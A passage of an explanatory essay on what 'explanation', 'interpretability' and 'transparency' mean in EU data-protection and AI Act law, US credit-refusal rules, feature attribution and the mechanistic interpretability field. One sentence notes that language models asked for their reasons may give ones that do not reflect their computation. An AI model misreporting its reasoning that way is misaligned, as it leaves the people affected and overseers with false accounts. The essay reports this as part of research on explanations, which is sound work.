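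The suggestion is cautious, since the judges said only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must also be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it used them, but the corresponding paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data were used. The press release isn't binding, but the Court's formal answer supports the broader version because it refers to the procedure and principles actually applied, so a company that merely listed the data would be taking a risk.

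### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret, or because it contains other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, rather than the company, then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

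It is less clear how people in CK's position can find out whether an explanation is true. Hers was concise and easy to understand, but it seemed to contradict the facts. The judges replied that if the company had used a different profile to assess her, it would have to explain why the results differed, and that she could use other rights to see the profile and check her personal data. The expert's list of comparable scores was meant to let her confirm for herself that the explanation matched the calculation, but the judges did not give her a way to do this. Data protection authorities could check, because they can demand all the information they need for their work, but an individual who receives a plausible explanation has little reason to ask them to.

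### Different duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and it uses the terms interpretability, explainability and transparency, or closely related words. Its broadest definition of transparency is in Recital 27, which draws on 2019 guidelines from an expert group set up by the European Commission. Transparency there means that AI systems are suitably traceable and explainable, that people know when they are dealing with one, that deployers know a system's capabilities and limits, and that the people affected know their rights. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, that uses an AI system, while the provider is the company that develops it.

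The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* is narrower, requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must give the deployer this transparency, largely through instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system lacks this ability could argue that it has nothing to describe.

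"Interpret" in Article 13 need not have much to do with interpretability as safety researchers understand it. Suppose a bank's staff know that a score of 640 corresponds to a 3% risk of default, and that scores are less reliable for applicants under 25. They can interpret the output and use it sensibly without knowing how the model calculated it. Recital 72 goes further and calls for deployers to be able to understand how the system works. The engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information*, from the aai-institute, recommends explainability techniques as a way to comply with Article 13. These may well help, but the article does not require any particular technique.

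Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly and avoid relying on them too much. Supervisors must also be able to override or stop the system. The aim resembles the "appropriate trust" that DARPA wanted to measure.

Only *Article 86* gives a role to the person affected by a decision. Under the European Commission's text, that person can demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment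 and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Shortly before the Act's adoption, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, noted that the Commission's first proposal had contained no such right and questioned what it would add if the GDPR already granted one. But Article 86, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence before refusing an applicant, the GDPR's right may not apply, but Article 86 could. The applicant might learn less under Article 86, though, because the bank has to explain the AI system's role and not necessarily its logic.

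The European consumer organisation BEUC wants to remove that difference. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court's reasoning in CK's case should also apply to Article 86, partly because both concern explanations that must be "meaningful". It also argues that people need enough information to recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight, before they can use their right to complain about it. This second argument is persuasive because the Court reasoned in the same way about the right to contest a decision. The argument from the shared word "meaningful" is weaker, because legislators could have copied "the logic involved" from the GDPR into Article 86 but chose other terms.

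### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, they start in August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it took effect on 2 August 2026. (The Act's duties for general-purpose models and for labelling AI-generated content have timetables of their own.)

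| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | Organisation that controls the data | Person subject to a fully automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic, which includes an explanation of the result | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret the output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
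| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the provider | People who supervise the system | Means to understand, override and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, in form |

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The right exists only for high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council have postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under a transitional rule that they also rewrote, if a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exceptions are the outright prohibitions and a 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Every system in use today was on the market before the start date. Read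 literally, the rule means that someone whom a bank refuses in December 2026 has a right under Article 86 but cannot claim it from anyone. A court might read the rule more generously, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

Under the transitional rule, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system can keep selling others of the same type and model under the old conditions. A scoring system that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 13 for as long as its design does not change significantly.

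One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were unfinished. Companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the Act, so the standards are the obvious place to define "sufficiently transparent". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, but people who want stricter rules could make the same complaint about Article 13, whose wording is as vague as before. The delay will help only if somebody uses it to define "sufficiently transparent".

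### What policy texts and policy experts mean by explanation

Other policies share the AI Act's vagueness. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) identified the themes in communications, reports, regulations and standards from the EU, the US and the UK since 2018, and compared them with research on explanation. It found that policies often rested on "coarse notions" of what an explanation is. The Commission's first AI strategy in 2018 treated explainability as a general aspiration, and its 2020 white paper barely mentioned it. The expert group's 2019 guidelines were more detailed but used a different word, "explicability", which also covered a system's purpose.

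Nannini and colleagues suggest that governments saw explanations chiefly as a tool for managing risk, and that researchers could not tell them what a valid explanation was. Vague rules leave much to the discretion of the company providing the explanation, which may then claim to follow a principle without changing anything. The review predates the final AI Act and the judgment in CK's case. The judgment has made the GDPR's requirement much more precise, but the criticism still applies to Article 13.

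For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts from European universities and public institutions who work on such policies. They asked what the experts meant by explainability and by contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision. The experts first sorted 40 cards, which showed ways of explaining or contesting decisions, into their own categories. They then discussed an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to detect welfare fraud, taking the roles of both the agency and a fictional claimant the algorithm had flagged. Finally, they explored a map of the academic literature.

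The interview participants distinguished between descriptive and normative explainability, or roughly between how a system reached a result and whether the result is justified. They also distinguished challenges in court from those through other channels, and individual from collective challenges. Like the Court of Justice, they thought that explanation and contestation depended on each other. They added that neither was effective if the policy behind the system conflicted with the values of trustworthy AI.

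Suppose a welfare agency correctly tells a claimant that its algorithm flagged her for inspection because her income varies from month to month. She may object that irregular work is no reason to suspect anyone of fraud. The Court's standard would help her discover the rule, but it is seriously limited because she would need some other law, or a political campaign, to get rid of that rule.

The fourteen experts interviewed, some of whom the researchers found through their own contacts, are not a representative sample of policymakers, and the only claimant in the study was imaginary. The interviews are better evidence that specialists draw distinctions missing from the statutes than of how common each view is.

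### Could current methods meet the Court's standard?

For many systems, a company can produce a counterfactual without looking inside the model, by changing one input, running the system again and recording the result. This works for a neural network as well as for a simple scorecard, and the finding is reliable for the change tested. If CK's score had passed the threshold when the company replaced one year at her address with three, it could truthfully have told her so. On a lenient reading of the judgment, the methods of 2017 may therefore be good enough for a system that uses a modest number of recorded facts.

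As with the hospital scorecard, several counterfactuals can be true at once, but here the company has an interest in which one it gives. A bank may truthfully tell an applicant that it would have accepted her with €200 more income a month. If it would also have accepted her at an address across the river, it may prefer not to say so, although only the second fact would give her reason to suspect discrimination. A single counterfactual also leaves out the other data the system used, which the judges want people to know about.

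A company could add a feature attribution to show which inputs counted most, which is close to the minimum that Goodman and Flaxman had in mind. But such estimates are not always faithful, and an explanation that misdescribes the calculation does not describe the procedure "actually applied". If researchers could trace every step of a network's computation, the full trace would be faithful, but it would also be the sort of detailed description that the judges found insufficient. Someone would have to summarise it and then show that the summary was accurate. For ordinary credit scoring, the safest course is probably to use a model simple enough for people to follow directly, as Cynthia Rudin recommends.

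Large language models are harder to explain in this way. Their input may be an entire file of letters and forms, a slight change of wording can alter the answer, and the answer may differ between two runs on the same file. When asked for its reasons, a model may give ones that do not reflect what it computed. According to Schmude and colleagues, the expert group's guidelines accepted other measures, such as traceability and auditability, where technical constraints made an explanation impossible. The Court made no such allowance, so a company that cannot explain its system's decisions should not let the system make them alone.

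It could instead have an employee approve each decision to try to avoid Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling makes this risky, at least for credit scores, if the employee draws strongly on the score every time.

Researchers could test whether an explanation that meets the Court's standard helps people contest a decision. They could give volunteers a refusal and an explanation, plant an error in some of the cases, and count how many volunteers find the error. Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal for evaluating explanations would support such an experiment.

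### The three tests

The legal vocabulary has worked well for joint action. No GDPR article is called "right to explanation". The phrase spread through academic papers about the regulation and now appears in the heading of Article 86 of the AI Act, and the Court of Justice has adopted nearly the same words. In CK's case, a customer, a regulator and several courts relied on "meaningful information" to demand an account from a company that did not want to give one. The company had no choice, so this was not the cooperation between rough equals that Bowker and Star had in mind. However, scholars, regulators and consumer groups developed the idea together while disagreeing about its content.

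The GDPR also now has a working definition of an explanation, because the courts have indicated what falls short of one. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" did not satisfy the Austrian court, and a bare formula would not satisfy the Court of Justice. What would breach Article 13 of the AI Act is not yet as clear.

On the third test, scholars noticed the conflicting meanings a year before the GDPR began to apply, but the institutions took much longer. CK won her case in 2019 but did not learn what explanation she was entitled to until 2025. A similar conflict is already visible in the AI Act. A provider may tell a bank enough to interpret a score but not enough to explain it to a refused applicant, who will ask the bank. Standards writers have until December 2027 to prevent that.

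## Explaining a refused loan

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before the term "explainable AI" was common. The rule dates from when lenders relied on loan officers and simple scorecards, but it also applies to machine-learning models. Lenders who use such models therefore have to explain refusals in letters to applicants.

All three words now appear in discussions of these letters. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a 2013 article for bank compliance staff in Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes the letters as "providing transparency to the credit underwriting process". *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a factsheet from the research organisation FinRegLab, calls the methods that lenders use to find reasons for a refusal "explainability techniques". Federal bank regulators list "interpretability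 measures" among the checks a bank might run on the model itself.

### What the letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the rules on refusals in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses the loan, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

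The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, although listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Another federal law requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind any credit score they used, but those factors cannot replace the lender's own reasons.

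The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. But if the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The EU's Court of Justice asks for much more than US law does, because it wants people to understand the procedure a company applied to their data. An American applicant may get only a short list of factors, but the list has to be true, and the applicant does not have to sue to get it.

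A lender that uses a scoring system has to calculate which factors to give as reasons for a refusal. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, both of which identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 5 for credit history. If applicants at or just above the minimum averaged 15 and 12, the larger shortfall under the first method is in credit history. If all applicants averaged 25 and 14, the larger shortfall under the second method is in income. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

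In this example the lender can list both factors, but the choice of method matters more when a model has hundreds of inputs. Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as on a scorecard. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so there are no separate points to compare.

### Guidance that regulators have withdrawn or replaced

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not base credit decisions on a model so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons for those decisions. A law firm's summary on JD Supra advised lenders to make sure they understood their models well enough, and warned that using another company's model was no excuse. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders who use AI not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms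 if those reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The legal duty did not change, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B still forbids lenders to tick the closest reason on a form when it is not the real one, according to a copy checked in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules. The circulars had mostly applied existing rules to new technology, but withdrawing them removed a warning to lenders that the CFPB was paying attention to complex models.

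A separate dispute concerns discrimination rather than refusal letters. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued the CFPB in October 2026 for eliminating or narrowing three long-standing protections in Regulation B.

Bank regulators have also rewritten their advice on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with new guidance, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It suggests "interpretability measures" as one way to check that a model's design is sound when studying the underlying theory would be less practical, but it does not define them. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in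 assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

The April guidance does not cover AI agents or generative AI such as language models. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, which deals mainly with those systems and includes credit decisions among their uses. (The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with a recent executive order.) *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of many factors that a bank could consider when it classifies a use by risk. The framework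 imposes no new requirements and leaves existing legal duties in place.

The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has also published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Colorado has gone further with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This kind of transparency differs from a list of reasons, because an applicant could receive several hundred accurate facts without learning which ones affected the decision.

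### How feature attribution divides the blame

When a model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, a lender can look for reasons with feature attribution. Two especially common tools are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation, but only for applications similar to the original. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game.

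For a refused loan, the "payoff" is the number of points the applicant lost. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with an application that has none of the harmful factors.
2. Add the factors one at a time and note how many points each one costs when it arrives.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors.
4. Average the cost of each factor over all the orders.

A hypothetical lender starts each applicant at 100 points and requires 75 for a loan. It deducts 30 points for high debt combined with a short credit history, but none for either alone. Perhaps it has found that people with high debt usually keep up their payments if they have a long record of repayment. It deducts 20 points for low income in every case. An applicant with all three factors scores 50, so the lender refuses the loan.

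Three factors can be added in six orders. High debt doesn't change the score if it is added before the short history, but lowers it by 30 points if added after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so the average for debt is 15 points. The same reasoning gives 15 for the short history, while low income lowers the score by 20 points in every order. The three values add up to the 50 points lost, and low income is the main reason.

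A second method takes the complete application and removes one factor at a time. Removing the high debt means the short history no longer matters either, and the score rises by 30. Removing the short history also adds 30, while removing the low income adds 20. By this method, debt and history are the main reasons. The three effects add up to 80, more than the applicant lost, because the method counts the same 30 points twice.

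| Factor | Shapley value | Points gained by removing it | New score | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 15 | 30 | 80 | Approval |
| Short credit history | 15 | 30 | 80 | Approval |
| Low income | 20 | 20 | 70 | Refusal |

Both methods are correct. Shapley values divide the whole loss among the factors, whereas removal shows what would happen if one factor changed. The difference could matter a great deal to the applicant. If she reads that low income was the main reason and takes a second job, she will score 70 and the lender will refuse her again, but she will pass if she pays off her debts.

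Here too, the lender could list all three factors. With a larger model, the choice of method might decide which four factors appear in the letter. The CFPB's demand for accuracy wouldn't determine which method to use, because each list is accurate about something. Real models also present practical difficulties. Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually approximates the average or uses shortcuts. Most models cannot run with the income missing, so the software typically fills in incomes from other people. Whose incomes it uses can change the result, much as the choice between the CFPB's two averages can.

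### How people in companies use explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. They found that most of the explanations in use went to machine-learning engineers debugging their models, rather than to the people the models affected. Refusal letters are an exception because the law requires lenders to send them.

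The engineers were not always good at reading the explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a dataset about people's incomes, such as replacing missing ages with the average. They watched 11 data scientists explore the data with either SHAP or a readable model that charts the effect of each factor, then surveyed 197 data scientists. The participants often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some used the tools to explain away suspicious patterns.

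Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied conflicts between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including one of German credit applicants. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, or whether a feature had raised or lowered the result. The researchers also ran an online study asking data scientists how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

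More recent interviews suggest that the problems in these studies lasted. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in text-processing software between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight used SHAP-based methods and seven used LIME. Eleven said their methods did not meet their needs. Several were unsure how to evaluate an explanation or what new regulations required of them.

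Seven of the 15 called "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeable. But ten said that explainability was about a model's outputs, so at least two of the seven must have given it a separate meaning. Ten also said that interpretability was about a model's inner workings. Together, these two definitions are almost the reverse of those in the US government's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The people in industry used the terms more consistently than the academics.

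Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 experts, and only one of the 15 who took part worked in financial services, so the counts cannot show how common each view is among lenders. They do show that people who work with explanations professionally can mean different things by the same words. Most of the 15 thought common definitions were important, and several said the lack of clear terms and standards was an obstacle to using explanations in practice.

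### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using only models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the model itself, and that any less faithful explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matches a model's behaviour for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

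Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She found that simple models usually did about as well as complex ones when the data consisted of meaningful facts, such as income and payment history. She argued that this is because many models often fit such data almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She suggested that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an unreadable model if a readable one performs as well.

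A 2018 competition gave Rudin an example from lending, which she and Joanna Radin describe in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, supplied 23 facts about each of roughly 10,000 applicants for loans secured on their homes. Entrants had to predict who would repay and explain the predictions. The organisers expected teams to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin's team at Duke built a readable model that combined the facts into ten smaller scores and then into an overall risk. It was about as accurate as the best black box the team could make, and FICO gave it a special award. The first prize went to a team from IBM that had also used short, readable rules.

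One objection is that 23 carefully prepared facts are an easy case. A lender with years of raw bank transactions may gain more accuracy from a complex model, and even a small gain can be worth a lot of money across a large loan book. This does not refute Rudin's claim about accuracy, which was mainly about data with meaningful features. But the lender should at least build the readable model and measure the difference in accuracy.

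People can also misuse a model they can read, and some misplaced their trust in the readable model in Kaur and colleagues' study. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but no better at knowing when to follow them. Seeing the workings also made people less likely to notice some of the model's serious mistakes, perhaps because the screen showed too much information.

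A readable model doesn't settle which reasons a lender should put in a letter, either. Anyone can read the invented model above, yet the two methods rank its factors differently. But because the lender can read the model, it can see why the rankings differ and could write "high debt combined with a short credit history", which is more accurate than either ranking and more useful to the applicant. This is a better argument for readable models in lending than the result of one competition.

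### How far the words have helped

Refusal letters do well on joint action, the first of the three tests, but the newer vocabulary deserves little of the credit. Regulation B, which uses the word "reasons", has made lenders, regulators and the suppliers of credit scores work on the same letters for decades. "Explainability" has since given data scientists and compliance staff a common name for part of that work, which they would have had to do anyway.

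The letters also have a good working definition, since a lender that writes only "insufficient score" has clearly broken the rule. The "interpretability measures" in the April guidance and "explainability" in the OCC's list of risk factors are so vague that a bank could satisfy both with almost any chart.

Lending does worst on the third test, whether anyone notices conflicts before a decision depends on them. The CFPB warned in circulars that complex models and ready-made checklists could produce false reasons, but then withdrew the circulars. Researchers showed that attribution methods contradict one another, but a lender that runs only one method will never see the contradiction, and neither will the applicant. FinRegLab suggests that lenders test how reliable a technique is in the setting where they use it. They could start by running two methods on the same refusals and counting how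 often the letters would differ.

### Barclays looks inside language models

Banks now also use language models, and nobody has a readable model that could replace them. Two researchers at Barclays have therefore turned to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, though researchers dispute how much the word "mechanistic" should cover. The trade publication Risk.net published their work, *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), in September 2026.

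An earlier version, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), distinguishes this approach from post-hoc explanations and from behavioural methods, which change a model's inputs and observe its outputs. Researchers can trace circuits, groups of components that together perform a small part of a task. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can often name. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the output changes. Tatsat and Shater tried such methods on tasks including trading strategies, judging the tone of financial news, and detecting bias and invented facts.

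They believed they were the first to apply the approach in finance, but *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already applied it to fair lending. That paper studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, identified possible violations of fair lending law. The researchers swapped pieces of the model's internal activity between two versions of a prompt and found a handful of components that strongly affected the answer.

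This kind of evidence has an advantage over feature attribution, because someone who claims that a component matters can test the claim by changing the component. It could help a bank's staff discover why a model misreads certain documents, or watch for a known fault while the model is in use. Neither paper, though, explains a refusal to an applicant. A lender cannot write in its letter that a feature in the middle of a network was unusually active. It would have to connect the feature to a fact in the application and show that it had named the feature accurately. American bank regulators haven't set a standard for such evidence, since their April guidance excludes language models and the OCC's November framework imposes no requirements.

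In October, Risk.net interviewed the two researchers for a podcast titled *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). The podcast's description refers to the same work as a method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The change from "explainability" to "interpretability" makes no difference to staff who want to monitor a model. But a compliance officer who bought the method as "explainability" and expected it to supply the reasons for refusal letters would still have to find those reasons some other way.

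## The dispute over the name "mechanistic interpretability"

Chris Olah introduced the name "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was studying image-recognition networks at the AI company OpenAI. He used it for the approach that the Barclays researchers borrowed, the demanding work of using the connections between a network's parts to work out what those parts compute. The name is now used so broadly that even specialists ask what it excludes. Since December 2025, two of the laboratories best known for this research have stopped treating a complete explanation of a model as their main goal.

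### From images to language

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to the Circuits thread, a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers, published in 2020 and 2021. At the time, interpretability research dealt mostly with image classifiers. Its usual tool was the saliency map, a feature attribution that highlights the pixels that most influence a result. Critics were finding faults in these maps, and Olah has said he wanted a name to set the study of circuits apart from them.

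The Circuits articles tried to explain neurons, the small computing units of a network, through their weights. Suppose a neuron responds to cars, and its strongest weights connect it to earlier neurons that detect windows in the upper part of a picture and wheels in the lower part. These weights show how the network recognises a car, whereas a saliency map would show only that the wheels mattered.

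Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and in 2021 turned to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They compared their work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped it would explain current safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in future models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) still treats what they wrote as a statement of the field's original motives.

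### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the label, two technical and two cultural:

1. Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
2. Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals.
3. Narrow cultural: any research by the mechanistic interpretability community.
4. Broad cultural: any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

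A discovery from 2022 illustrates the narrow technical sense. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model can predict that "B" comes next. Induction heads help it do this by searching for an earlier "A" and working with other components that attend to whatever followed it. This explanation is causal, so researchers can test it by disabling the components.

Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. The induction heads explanation would not qualify, because it does not cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it turns what it finds into the answer "B". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, this standard would exclude most early work in the field, and few people have adopted it.

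The cultural senses depend on who did the research. Suppose a computational linguist and an AI safety researcher each train the same probe to read deception from a model's activations, and neither checks whether the model uses that information. Both probes are mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Only the safety researcher's probe is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense.

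### Two communities with similar methods

Computational linguists began looking for grammar inside neural networks in about 2016. They had their own workshop by 2018 and a track at their main conference by 2020. When the Circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, others were already pursuing similar goals, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say the Circuits researchers did not engage with them. Popular beginners' guides to mechanistic interpretability often cover the literature only from 2021 or 2022. The older community has since had good reasons, money and prestige, to adopt the newer community's label. The shared name can therefore make two groups with different training, conferences and reading lists look like one.

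Saphra and Wiegreffe also claim that the newer community often reinvents the older one's methods and rediscovers its findings. They support this by comparing the two literatures. Linguists were adding and subtracting vectors representing words a decade ago, and safety researchers now do the same with similar vectors to steer models. Both groups have tried to tie concepts to single neurons and found that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Both have also argued about whether finding information inside a network proves that the network uses it.

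These parallels are strong evidence that the two groups overlap, but weaker evidence that effort was wasted. Some of the later work went further, such as the work on induction heads, which explained how pairs of attention heads interact, whereas earlier studies had described heads one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and note that the newer community more often backs its readings of attention with causal tests. It is also unclear whether the label caused the repetition, since researchers who came from computer vision and AI safety might have overlooked linguists' papers whatever they called their own work.

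The clearest harm may be that researchers had to learn some lessons twice. By 2019, linguists knew that a badly designed probe could appear to extract more information from random representations than from a trained network's, so a probe's success meant little without a baseline. Researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent much of 2024 on a newer tool before comparing it with simpler methods and deciding that it deserved less of their time.

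The division has narrowed since 2024. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, non-profit organisations and several universities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November and co-authored by Saphra, reports that scattered communities have increasingly converged under the term. It treats work from as early as 1986 as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. That is close to the broadest of the four senses, so the communities seem to have converged partly by broadening the term.

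### Taking a network apart

The original aim was to divide a model into parts that people could understand, and then explain how the parts work together. Neurons were the obvious parts to start with, but many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several of them. Suppose a network has to represent three concepts with two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative:

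| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in that concept's row and adds the two results. If only a cat is present, the result is 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others. The network can treat negative results as zero, which leaves only cat. If a cat and a car are both present, each scores about 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and the network detects nothing. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to read, because the first one is active for all three concepts and has no meaning by itself.

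A sparse autoencoder is supposed to undo this packing. Researchers train it to turn a model's activity into a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at once, and then to rebuild the original activity from that list. In the example, it should recover three features from two neurons. In a real model, the rebuilt activity never exactly matches the original, and nobody knows whether the difference matters. A safety researcher might worry that the missing part contains something rare and dangerous.

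Another obstacle is that when researchers disable one component of a model, others may compensate, so an important component can look useless. Today's models also write long chains of reasoning, use software tools and hold conversations over many turns, which makes their behaviour much more complicated than predicting one letter. Superposition may also spread a concept over several layers of the network.

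### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

In December 2025, eight Google DeepMind researchers, including Neel Nanda, the head of its interpretability team, described their disappointment with sparse autoencoders in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In 2024 they had judged the method mainly by how accurately it could rebuild a model's activity with a given number of active features. Better designs improved that score, but the team could not say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. After six months they had learned little about whether the method would ever give them a readable account of a model.

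The researchers learned more once they used the autoencoders for specific tasks. They had predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Using autoencoders to make models forget information also worked poorly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

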